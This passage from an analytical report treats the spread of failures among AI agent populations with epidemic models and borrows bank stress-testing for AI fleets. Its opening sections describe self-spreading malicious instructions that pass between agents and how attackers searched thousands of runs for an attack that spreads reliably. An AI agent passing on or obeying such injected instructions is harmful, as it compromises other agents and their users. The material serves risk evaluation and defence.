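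This is good evidence that a low failure rate in ordinary tests is a poor guide to how easily a failure could spread. It isn't evidence of an outbreak, because Wu and colleagues wrote the unsafe work with a modified model, tested a single handover and did not estimate R. An agent may also carry out a harmful action without passing it on. The experiment can't show how rarely agents would start such a chain, since 20 normal tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

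### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

A reproduction number depends on the model, the network and the recovery rate, so a developer cannot measure it by testing the model alone. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the share of assistants infected in communities running Luna or Kimi ranged from none to all, even when workloads were similar. An earlier experiment, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), also found that spread depended on the agents' surroundings. In its simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, a malicious instruction spread quickly at first and then more slowly as fewer uninfected agents remained. It died out when it could no longer influence which memories the agents recalled.

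The usual equations may not have the right form. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted them to alarm spreading through a simulated crowd during an evacuation. A model in which agents could become alarmed again fitted better than one in which recovery brought immunity, but neither could reproduce both phases of the spread with one set of rates. The study also found no sign that alarm needed a critical mass to spread. Alarm is very different from a malicious instruction, but the better fit without immunity is a reason not to assume that agents cleaned of such an instruction stay safe.

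Copies of one model also share weaknesses in a way that people do not. A 10% chance of transmission could mean that every attack works on one contact in ten, or that one attack in ten works on every contact and the rest never work. With eight contacts per agent, R would be 0.8 in the first case. In the second, nine attacks in ten would have an R of 0 and the tenth would have an R of 8, enough to take over practically the whole fleet. Testers should therefore report the chance of transmission for each attack separately, because an average can hide the one attack that would spread.

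A developer can repair every copy of a shared model with a single update, an option doctors don't have. Even a partial update can be enough to stop the spread, since with an R of 2 it only has to make more than half of the agents immune. But the developer has to act quickly, because at that R the tenth round of infections brings about 1,000 new cases. If each round takes a day, the developer has ten days to react before then, but if each takes a minute, only ten minutes. People who run their own copies may also install the update late or never.

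Removing an infectious instruction from agents may achieve little if they aren't made immune and the source remains. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, for 41 time steps, a single file kept infecting new agents that read it, and it led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of 30 infections. A cleaned agent could have caught the instruction again from the same file.

Failures may also spread faster or slower in real networks than in laboratory ones. The simulated communities had only 30 members and a fixed schedule of tasks, and *AgentWorm* assumed five contacts for every agent. Real networks could have hubs with far more contacts, which would raise R, or long gaps between exchanges, which would give operators time to intervene. No one can say which effect is larger without field measurements of how often deployed agents exchange files and messages.

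Attackers make a measured R even less dependable, because they can keep trying until something spreads. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, finding an attack that spread reliably took 109 trial runs against GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 against GPT-5.6 Luna. The model calls for the Luna search cost only about $200. The researchers abandoned a search against the stronger Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, but Luna had looked even more resistant at the same stage.

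An R slightly below 1 therefore gives little protection against a determined attacker. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that at an R of 0.8, an attacker could reach the threshold by raising the chance of transmission by a quarter. At an R of 0.5, the attacker would have to double it. In the adoption example, keeping R at 0.5 would mean limiting the agent to 12.5% of people instead of 25%.

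## Stress tests, from banks to AI systems

A reproduction number measures how far a failure can spread between systems. Evaluators also need to know what a failure would do to the institutions around those systems. Bank supervisors have the most practice with that problem, and their main tool is the stress test, a calculation or exercise that estimates what would happen to a bank, or to the whole financial system, in a severe but plausible scenario. Supervisors mostly tested banks one at a time until the financial crisis of 2007–2009 convinced them that this was not enough.

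### How safe banks can make an unsafe system

Microprudential supervision aims to keep each bank sound, and macroprudential supervision aims to keep the whole system stable. These goals can conflict. A bank that has lost money can protect itself by selling bonds, and an examiner who looked only at that bank would approve. But if many banks sell the same bonds in the same week, the price falls, and losses on the bonds they still hold force them to sell more.

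Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied a related conflict in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank lowers its own chance of failing by spreading its money over many assets. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same assets and tend to fail together.

An invented example with two banks and two assets shows the effect. Each year, each asset has a 9% chance of a mild crash, which ruins a bank only if all its money is in that asset, and a 1% chance of a severe crash, which ruins a bank with at least half its money there. The assets crash independently, and two mild crashes in the same year ruin a bank that holds half of each.

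| | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each asset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that both banks fail | 1% | 2.8% |

Diversifying makes each bank much safer, but the two banks then fail together almost three times as often. If losing both would do more than ten times as much damage as losing one, the public is better off when each bank holds a different asset.

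In the models that Beale and colleagues studied, damage grows faster than the number of failed banks. The expected damage depends largely on how much risk the banks carry and how much their holdings differ. The researchers suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways, which might make the system safer with less need for extra capital.

Like a bank that diversifies, an organisation that switches to the most reliable AI model lowers its own risk but becomes more like everyone else. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI governance is still mostly microprudential and has few tools for risks that build up across several developers at once.

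### A stress test, step by step

The invented bank with £10 billion of deposits and £1.5 billion of cash can illustrate a complete test. Suppose the finance agent now manages 12% of the bank's deposits, well below the 25% at which the agent alone would exhaust the cash.

The supervisor first chooses a scenario. Here, a false report that the bank is in trouble spreads one morning. The agent moves 60% of the money it manages, as before, but customers acting for themselves also withdraw 6% of all deposits.

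First-round losses are the direct effects of the scenario. The agent moves £720 million and the other customers withdraw £600 million, which leaves the bank with £180 million. If the agent manages a share f of deposits, total withdrawals are

f × £6 billion + £0.6 billion,

which reach £1.5 billion when f is 15%. The other customers have therefore lowered the threshold from 25% to 15%, although the agent behaves exactly as it did before.

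Next, the supervisor considers how people and institutions would react to those losses. Suppose a second headline appears if the bank's cash falls below £500 million, and the agent then moves out 60% of the money it still manages there.

These reactions cause second-round losses. The agent still has £480 million at the bank and moves £288 million of it, so the bank ends the day £108 million short. A test that stopped after the first round would have missed this shortfall.

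The supervisor also needs a pass mark, which in this case is at least £300 million of cash at the end of the day.

| Share of deposits the agent manages | Cash after the first round | Cash after the second round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £600 million | £600 million (no second headline) | pass |
| 7% | £480 million | £312 million | pass |
| 10% | £300 million | £60 million | fail |
| 12% | £180 million | £108 million short | fail |
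| 15% | none | £360 million short | fail |

The second headline lowers the tipping threshold from 15% to about 10.7%. The pass mark adds a tolerance threshold at about 7.1%.

The last step is a remedy for banks that fail the test. With the agent at 12%, another £320 million of cash would leave the bank with £500 million after the first round, enough to prevent the second headline. The developer could achieve the same result by making the agent move money more slowly, which would protect every bank where its users keep their deposits.

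### Four kinds of test

In a bottom-up test, each bank calculates its own losses under the supervisor's scenario. The bank knows its loans and customers best, but it has a motive to underestimate its losses. In a top-down test, the supervisor estimates losses with its own model and a few broad statistics, which is cruder but treats all banks alike. Supervisors can use each method to check the other.

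A reverse stress test starts from failure and works backwards to the conditions that would cause it. The 10.7% threshold came from a small reverse test, which calculated the share of deposits that would exhaust the bank's cash if withdrawn. Nagaraj and Lee consider reverse tests the most important kind for AI agents, because analysts generally can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance. But a reverse test doesn't give the probability of failure, so the supervisor still has to judge how likely the false report is.

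In a system-wide test, the supervisor gives the same scenario to many kinds of firm, such as banks, insurers and investment funds, and asks what each would do. The supervisor then works out how those actions would affect prices and can ask the firms to respond again. Estimates of second-round losses are therefore based on the firms' own plans rather than the supervisor's guesses about them.

The Bank of England published the results of its first system-wide exercise in 2024. Robinson reports in *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook* that the Bank warned the sterling corporate bond market could face "a jump to illiquidity" under a large shock. The exercise also showed that some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not plan to lend to them. Testing the funds and the banks separately would not have revealed this mismatch.

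### What bank stress tests have caught and missed

The best-known success is the American test of spring 2009. The Federal Reserve and other agencies examined 19 large banking groups, found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital, and published the results for each group. In *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, described the test as one of the turning points of the crisis. The government's promise of capital to any bank that could not raise it privately was probably as important as the calculation, because without it, publishing ten bad results might have started a panic.

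Other stress tests gave no warning of failure. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guaranteed a large part of American mortgage debt, passed their regulator's stress test until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, blame a house-price scenario that was too mild and a model that the regulator left unchanged for years while the mortgage market changed.

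In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven. The two largest Irish banks passed, but that November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In the next year's test, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with more than twice the required capital. The test mainly measured capital, but Dexia became unable to borrow enough short-term money, and governments had to rescue it within three months.

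Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The bank was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's stress test. The test might have missed the problem anyway, because its main scenario assumed low interest rates, while the bank's losses came from rising rates.

AI agents did not cause that run, which suggests that the 6% in the invented scenario is mild. If customers acting for themselves withdrew 12% of deposits, the first-round threshold for the agent would fall from 15% to 5%. If they withdrew 25%, the bank would run out of cash even if nobody used the agent. An evaluator should report the scenario behind any threshold and show how much the threshold changes in worse scenarios.

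Passing a stress test can also lead supervisors to relax their rules. In December 2025, after the largest British banks passed that year's test, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital. The committee expected this to make lending easier, according to BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. Lowering the benchmark is reasonable if the test was sound, but if the test left out an important source of loss, banks would have less capital to absorb it.

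### Testing a fleet of agents from the inside

Nagaraj and Lee adapt both bottom-up and top-down tests to fleets of AI agents. Their bottom-up measure, the containment-mismatch index, compares the harm that an agent could do with the harm that its controls could stop or reverse in time:

mismatch = (w_e × reach) − (w_c × containment).

Reach is the harm the agent could do if it used all its abilities fully. Containment is the harm its controls could prevent or reverse if they worked perfectly. The weights w_e and w_c measure how much of reach and containment, respectively, is effective under given conditions. In a crisis, w_e tends to rise and w_c tends to fall, for example because human reviewers have too many cases to check. A positive mismatch means the agent could do more harm than its controls could prevent or reverse.

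The finance agent fits this formula. With 12% of deposits its reach is £1.2 billion, and w_e is 0.6 because it moves 60% of that money. The containment is the bank's £1.5 billion of cash, and w_c is also 0.6 because other customers have taken £600 million of it. The mismatch is

0.6 × £1.2 billion − 0.6 × £1.5 billion = −£180 million,

which is the cash left after the first round. On a quiet day the agent might move 2% of its money and the other customers nothing, for a mismatch of about −£1.48 billion. An evaluator who measured the index only on quiet days would think the bank had eight times as much room as it does.

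Containment counts only if it arrives in time, just as loans that a bank could call in over a month do not help it in a run that lasts a day. The index also treats types of harm separately, so good protection against financial loss cannot offset poor protection against leaked medical records. Nagaraj and Lee then take the expected shortfall of the index, as they did for a common shock, so that the result depends on bad conditions rather than the average day.

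They set an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm instead of using the index, because no control can make up for such harm afterwards.

The index for a whole fleet is the sum over all its agents, so one company's surplus can hide another's shortage. Suppose one company's agents could do £5 million more harm than its staff could reverse, while another company has £6 million of containment to spare. The total is a £1 million surplus, but the second company's reviewers are unlikely to help the first. Unless companies can share their controls, an evaluator should also total the shortages without subtracting the surpluses.

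### Testing it from the outside, and comparing the results

The top-down measure needs no details of individual agents. It is a statistical projection of how much harm a fleet would do in its worst periods, based on a few things an outsider could observe:

- how often attackers target the fleet
- how far it depends on a few models, prompts or tools
- how many steps agents take between human checks
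- the agents' total reach
- the time since the last validation
- the amount of containment
- how freely agents can prompt one another

An evaluator would estimate the importance of each of the seven drivers from records of past incidents. This is the harder half of the proposal, because a projection with that many drivers requires data on many large incidents, and large incidents are rare.

Their Theorem 2.13 shows that the two measures agree if and only if the observed drivers contain all the information needed to determine the bottom-up risk. A disagreement therefore points to a channel of harm that the drivers leave out, and the size of the disagreement shows how much that channel matters.

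For example, take two banks like the invented one, where the agent's share of deposits is 12%. At the first, other customers withdraw 6% of deposits, and the bank has £180 million left after the first round. At the second, other customers are more nervous and withdraw 12%, leaving the bank £420 million short. A projection based only on the agent's share would give both banks the same result. Its best estimate would be the average, a shortfall of £120 million, which is £300 million too pessimistic for the first bank and £300 million too optimistic for the second. The projection leaves out how other customers react, which an evaluator could discover by comparing the two banks.

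This is a useful check, but agreement between the measures doesn't prove that either is right. If both leave out the same channel, such as messages between agents, they can agree perfectly and both be too low. The theorem treats the bottom-up figure as the true risk, but in practice it is also an estimate. A disagreement could also come from bad data or too few incidents, so it is only a reason to investigate.

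### A capital rule for AI laboratories

Mehta's proposal borrows from Basel III, the international rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. It covers AI that laboratories use in their own research, testing and production, not the products they sell. Mehta chose this scope because laboratories often run their most capable models internally first, and few rules apply to that use.

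The main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = compute × autonomy × reach.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. If a model was trained with 100 units of compute and has an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2, its ECAR is 10. If the laboratory connects it to many more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.8, its ECAR rises to 40, although the model is unchanged. A fully isolated model would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for any model above a certain capability level.

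Two other measures adjust the safeguards. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours experts spend attacking the model, weighted less for testers who are less independent or have less access. As a placeholder, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary outside access. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model refuses forbidden requests, follows policy and uses tools with restraint under pressure from testers.

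A model with a high ECAR, few testing hours or a low robustness score would need larger buffers. These buffers are safety measures, including network isolation, restricted tools, slower deployment and independent audits. They would also grow across the industry when AI capabilities advanced quickly, much as Basel III lets regulators raise banks' capital requirements during a lending boom.

ECAR improves on tests of the model alone because it includes reach. But it scores reach relative to the most widely deployed model, which is a flaw in a measure of aggregate risk. If every laboratory doubled the reach of its models in a year, every reach score would stay the same. Mehta regards this moving scale as an advantage, and it works for ranking laboratories at one point in time, but it can't show that the industry as a whole is approaching a tipping threshold. The industry-wide trigger is based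 partly on ECAR, so it would detect growth in compute more reliably than growth in reach.

Adding up ECAR across laboratories would not capture similarity either. Ten laboratories with unrelated models and ten with copies of one model could have the same total. Mehta's plan tries to address this with a government coordinator that would collect failure reports and look for links between laboratories. For example, if testers at one laboratory found a new jailbreak, the coordinator could warn the others before attackers tried it on them. This could prevent some shared failures, but it depends on laboratories reporting quickly, and Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

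### What central banks have tested so far

The British Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests. In its April 2026 reply, the Bank of England agreed that such tests are valuable. It said it was analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, adding AI to tests of cyber defences and operations, and working with foreign authorities to simulate the conditions under which trading agents herd. It might also use the simulations to explore whether developers could build public goals, such as market stability, into the agents' objectives.

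In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that rapid advances in the most capable AI models had increased cyber and operational risks to the financial system. Its next report, in November, confirmed that the 2027 operational stress test will include a scenario involving these models. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the test will examine how individual institutions and the wider sector respond to incidents and restore services. A separate exercise in December 2026 will examine how the authorities coordinate when several AI incidents happen at once. In October an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider.

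These are mostly tests of banks' defences. They can show whether a bank could restore payments after an AI-assisted attack, but not whether thousands of properly working agents would drain its deposits. Business Quarter reports that in November the Financial Policy Committee thought widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each system worked as intended. The committee thought the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited.

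Other work concerns the price of AI companies. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank's second system-wide exercise, now under way, includes a fall in AI valuations as part of a global recession. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank estimates the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. Investors could lose a great deal if those companies disappointed them, but that risk doesn't depend on banks using AI agents.

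Project Logos comes closest to testing a population of AI systems. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, runs it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Comparing the two can help show whether herding comes from the language models or from the market. The project also aims to study what amplifies similar decisions under stress, which could provide the evidence missing from Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture about agents that defer to one another more in a crisis.

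| Exercise | What it tests | Does it run many AI systems together? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational stress test, 2027 | How firms withstand and recover from AI-related disruption | No |
| Authorities' exercise, December 2026 | How authorities coordinate during several incidents | No |
| Cloud simulation, October 2026 | How firms cope with the disruption of a shared provider | No |
| System-wide exercise on private markets | Lending in a recession with a fall in AI valuations | No |
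| Project Logos | How language models manage investments in a simulated market | Yes |

When Project Logos began in June 2026, it had published its aims but no results. It covers investment portfolios, so even thorough results would not give a threshold for agents that move bank deposits. The Bank of England is discussing turmoil caused by AI as a possible subject for its next system-wide exercise, but Claims Journal reports that the Bank has not decided. Such an exercise could include both banks and the agents' developers, who know how their systems react to bad news.

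The European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on a few outside providers increases operational risk for companies and public authorities. An accompanying study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), considers the effects of AI adoption on finance and the wider economy. A stress test would start from the fact that many firms share a provider, assume that the provider fails for a day, and work out which payments, trades and customer services would stop.

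Authorities are also considering remedies, such as the one reported in Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch that stopped every trading agent could end a spiral of selling, but it would also remove any agents that were buying. A stress test should therefore include the remedy as well as the crisis, to check that the remedy does not itself become a common shock.

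### What could replace capital

A common objection to applying bank stress tests to AI is that AI has no clear counterpart to capital. A hospital, for example, can't hold a reserve of privacy to offset leaked records. When a bank fails its test, the supervisor can require it to add a specific amount of capital, and each extra £1 million absorbs £1 million of losses, whatever caused them. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this works because capital and losses are both money, and because a later payment can make up for a financial loss.

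They conclude that an evaluator should specify acceptable combinations of controls rather than a single amount. A combination might include fewer permissions for agents, more human review or a smaller share of deployments on one model. Combinations are harder to compare between firms than a single amount, and they leave more room for dispute.

The objection rules out a single capital ratio for AI, but not stress tests. The pass mark for an operational test can be a time limit, such as the number of hours within which a bank must resume payments. Many AI systems also rely on spare capacity, even if it isn't money. The clinics in the earlier example could cope when up to 30% of their AI assistants failed, and a court office can clear only so many cases each week. For harms that money can repair, such as mistaken payments, ordinary capital or insurance would also work.

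Irreversible harm is the difficult case. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention, not detection, can make it acceptable, assuming that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action. Designers can sometimes make interception possible. For example, a bank can hold every large transfer for an hour so that reviewers have time to stop it. An evaluator should therefore check which actions really are irreversible before deciding that only prevention will work.

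### Tests without reported exposures

Banks have to report their loans, deposits and capital to supervisors in a standard form, but AI developers have no comparable duty to report how many hospitals or banks depend on each model, or how much money their agents control. In the finance example, neither the developer nor the bank can calculate the threshold alone, because the developer knows how much money the agent manages but not how much cash the bank has, and the bank knows its cash but may not know which customers use the agent.

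British law offers a partial solution. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, which lets financial regulators oversee the services it provides to banks. The Treasury had not yet designated any companies when the Bank of England wrote to the Treasury Committee in April 2026. Designation would cover only companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, so it would not help with clinics or courts.

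A top-down projection is impossible without a record of exposures and incidents. A reverse test needs less data, because the evaluator can calculate the threshold first and then check whether actual use could be near it. If the threshold is 10.7% and the agent's share is certainly below 2%, a rough estimate of the share is enough. If the share could be anywhere between 5% and 20%, the test is inconclusive, but the supervisor then knows that a more precise estimate of the share is needed.

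### When everyone prepares for the same test

A common test can also make the institutions that take it more alike. In 2013, Bernanke gave this as one reason for not publishing the full details of the Federal Reserve's models. He warned that banks might copy the models instead of building their own, and that the resulting "model monoculture" could leave all of them exposed to the same mistake. Beale and colleagues described the same dilemma, but here the regulator would be making the banks more alike.

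The same could happen to AI developers. Suppose ten developers have models with different weaknesses, so that each of ten attacks would defeat only one model. A regulator then tests all the models against an eleventh attack, and the developers all install the same safety filter to pass. If the filter introduced a flaw, a twelfth attack could exploit it to defeat all ten models. Each model would have a better test result, but the chance of them all failing together would have risen.

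The danger is smaller if the test sets a required result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. Regulators can also change the scenarios each year and keep some of them secret until the test begins. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test, and the history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows how long a regulator can keep using a bad model.

A better safeguard would be to measure similarity as part of the test, by comparing which cases each model fails before and after the developers make their changes. If each model's failure rate fell from 10% to 5% but the models now failed on the same cases, the chance of any two failing together would rise from 1% (if their failures had been independent) to 5%. A regulator who looked only at the individual results would record an improvement for every developer.

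## Evaluating whole populations of AI systems

Ecosystem-level evaluation examines a population of AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. A simple form is checking whether several developers' models fail on the same cases. Researchers have proposed more ambitious forms since 2023, but few of these produce a threshold.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers an AI system and its technical parts, the human-interaction layer covers people using the system, and the systemic-impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, this means measuring how often the system makes false statements, whether people believe them, and whether trust in the news falls as more people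 use the system.

A good result at one layer doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are false and users believe half of those. Then 1% of its answers mislead somebody. If a new design makes the answers look more official and users believe all the false ones, the share of misleading answers doubles to 2%, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed.

The systemic layer matters partly because some harms are too small to notice in a study of individual users. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot raises the yearly rate of some disorder from 1% to 1.1%. Among ten million users, that is 10,000 extra cases a year. But researchers would need about 160,000 users and 160,000 non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

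Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of by October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few examined human interaction or systemic effects. To evaluate systemic effects, they suggest pilot studies and staged releases, impact assessments, and forecasts or simulations. Their framework helps an evaluator notice what kind of evidence is missing, but it doesn't provide a way to derive a threshold from the evidence.

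### People whom every system fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analyzes outcomes by person instead of by model. Someone whose bank's voice recognition doesn't understand them can switch banks, unless every bank's system fails them too. The paper records results in a failure matrix, which has a row for each person, a column for each system, and a 1 wherever that system fails that person. A systemic failure occurs when a person's row contains only ones, meaning that every system fails them.

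In one example, three firms consider the same ten excellent job applicants, and each wrongly rejects two of them, an error rate of 20%. If all three firms reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If each firm rejects a different two, six people miss out on one offer each, and everyone still has at least two.

If systems failed independently, the share of cases that all of them got wrong would be the product of their error rates. Toups and colleagues compared this expected share with the actual results of commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They used 11 sets of test cases, with three systems for each set. The table shows four of these sets.

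| Task | Error rate of the best system | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Opinions in reviews (YELP) | 4.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Opinions in reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On the spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. A second opinion therefore helped much less than the individual error rates suggested. When the best system failed, both of the others failed too 59% of the time, compared with 12% if they had been independent.

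Improving one system did little to fix the cases that every system got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system cut its errors on the WAIMAI reviews by 303. It corrected its errors on 78 reviews that both competitors also got wrong, but it began to misjudge 78 others that they got wrong, so the number of systemic failures stayed the same. Across all the improvements in the study, only 10% of the gains were on cases that both other systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors available to fix.

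Human experts also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. When two dermatologists assessed 656 photographs of skin lesions, both were wrong on the same photograph more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, and the excess was larger than for two AI models. An evaluator therefore needs a human comparison before attributing joint failures to AI. However, the models' joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected under independence on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest, whereas the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

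Systems can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose three systems have nothing in common, and each fails on 65% of hard cases and 5% of easy ones. If a quarter of cases are hard, each system's overall error rate is 20%. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on 0.8% of cases, but they actually fail together on 6.9%.

Toups and colleagues fitted a similar model to their data. On average, the model could match the results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as the overall error rate implied, which they consider extreme. Systems also failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but they failed on some faces that nearly everyone read the same way. So difficulty probably explains part of the pattern. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared data or components explain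 the rest, because the companies disclosed too little about their systems.

The systems date from 2020 to 2022, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The method still works for any set of systems that an evaluator can test on the same cases. It can produce a tolerance threshold if someone sets a limit. For example, if every available system fails the same 0.5% of people, and a regulator accepts at most 1,000 people without a working service, the threshold is 200,000 users. It can't produce a tipping threshold, because the matrix records each system's answers separately, not how systems react to one another.

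### Thresholds from ecology

Ecologists model populations that react to one another. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems, to illustrate how evaluators could use ecological theory.

A well-known result from the ecologist Robert May shows how such a model can yield a threshold. In 1972 he considered a community of S species, each of which would return to its normal level after a disturbance if it were alone. A fraction C of the possible effects of one species on another are present, with random signs and a typical strength σ, measured against each species' own tendency to recover. If S is large, the community is almost certainly stable when

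σ × √(S × C) < 1,

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is above 1.

If the same rule held for AI agents, with C = 10% and σ = 0.1, the tipping threshold would be 1,000 agents, since 0.1 × √(1,000 × 0.1) = 1. Doubling how strongly the agents react to one another would lower the threshold to 250, even though every agent would still be stable when tested alone.

The rule is hard to apply to real agents. May assumed that effects are random, whereas copies of one model might all react in the same direction. An evaluator would also have to measure σ by disturbing one agent and recording how much others change. Even then, instability means only that small disturbances grow, and whether this harms anyone depends on what the agents control.

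### Following a failure through connected parts

An AI product often combines parts from several organisations, such as a model, a database and a safety filter. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators should examine how these parts affect one another, which they call the cascade.

In one example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to match. A moment of stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report. An audit of the language model would miss the overreaction, because the model responded sensibly to the crisis plan it received. An audit of the whole chatbot might detect the overreaction but not its cause.

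Neumann and Singh analyze cascades by component, to find where an effect arises, and by stakeholder, to find who could have seen or prevented it. Often nobody can see the whole chain. Agents make this harder because they may choose their tools while they work, so the same product can have a different chain each time it runs.

To audit a cascade, an evaluator would record what passes between the parts, change their settings and compare the results. A product with only ten parts, each with three settings, has 59,049 possible configurations. Testing 27 well-chosen configurations is enough to cover every pair of settings, though these tests could still miss a fault that requires three particular settings. The audit would explain how a harm arises but would not establish a threshold.

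*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more specific rule for failures that pass between agents. The auditor starts from a suspicious message, uses its identifier and timestamps to trace the fault back to its origin, then traces it forward to see whether it has affected more than one agent. The same records could also supply a reproduction number, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the fault. If 40 affected agents passed the fault on to 30 others in total, the reproduction number would be 0.75, below the threshold of 1. The auditor would have to leave out agents affected too recently to have passed it on.

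*Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution* (2026) proposes using the curvature of the communication network to warn of risk before any message breaks a rule. Curvature is high when connected agents mostly communicate with the same others. In the paper's illustration, it rises above 0.3 as the agents form an echo chamber, while their messages still look harmless. Rule-breaking appears later and spreads along the same links. But the researchers induced risky behaviour to create their data, so 0.3 may be the wrong level for other agents. Agents may also communicate closely because they are working well on the same task, so an evaluator would need to know how often the warning is a false alarm.

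### Scenarios and research agendas

An evaluator also has to decide which collective failures to look for. Darius and colleagues list 17 failures in seven categories, which they drew from the literature and from scenarios about electricity grids and welfare offices. In the welfare scenario, one agency's agent wrongly labels a citizen as high-risk. Other agencies' agents use similar data, reach the same conclusion and treat the agreement as confirmation. The citizen then applies for less help to avoid scrutiny, and the agencies could mistake this for a fall in need.

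The list includes some easily overlooked failures, such as agents losing trust in a system and leaving it. If each departure makes the system less useful to the remaining agents, departures could spread in the way Granovetter described for riots. An evaluator could estimate a tipping threshold by measuring how many departures each agent would tolerate before leaving. Darius and colleagues don't attempt such calculations. Their diagrams show which agents influence which, but not how strongly or when, so simulating them would require more detail.

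*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for red-teaming of several agents working together and for monitoring of groups of agents after deployment, and notes that audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsolved problems by whether experts disagree on the science, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what experts already agree on. Each type of problem needs a different solution. For instance, more research could settle how well simulations predict real populations, but it wouldn't make a company publish results it already has.

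### Changing the number and mix of agents

A population experiment tests collective behaviour directly. The researcher chooses the agents, the environment and the ways they can interact, then runs many populations that differ in one respect.

In the pricing experiments, Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers, and Lee varied the mix of models. Such experiments can identify a threshold, but only for the conditions they simulate. For example, if a regulator would accept prices up to 10% above the competitive level, the market that Keppo and colleagues simulated would need at least five patient sellers, because four still charged 11% above that level.

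When estimating the chance of a collective failure, the number of populations tested matters more than the number of agents in each. Agents in a population influence one another, so a run with 1,000 agents gives only one observation of whether the population fails. Twenty runs without a collective failure therefore put no tighter an upper limit on the failure rate than 20 tests of a single model without a failure would.

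A tipping threshold that is sharp among a million agents will look gradual among 30, because chance has more influence in a small group. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment at several population sizes and check whether the estimated threshold stabilizes as the population grows.

### Whether simulated populations predict real ones

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues considered simulated human participants too new to support responsible decisions about AI development. Simulations have since become more common, including in central banks' research on herding, but a realistic-looking simulation can still give wrong predictions.

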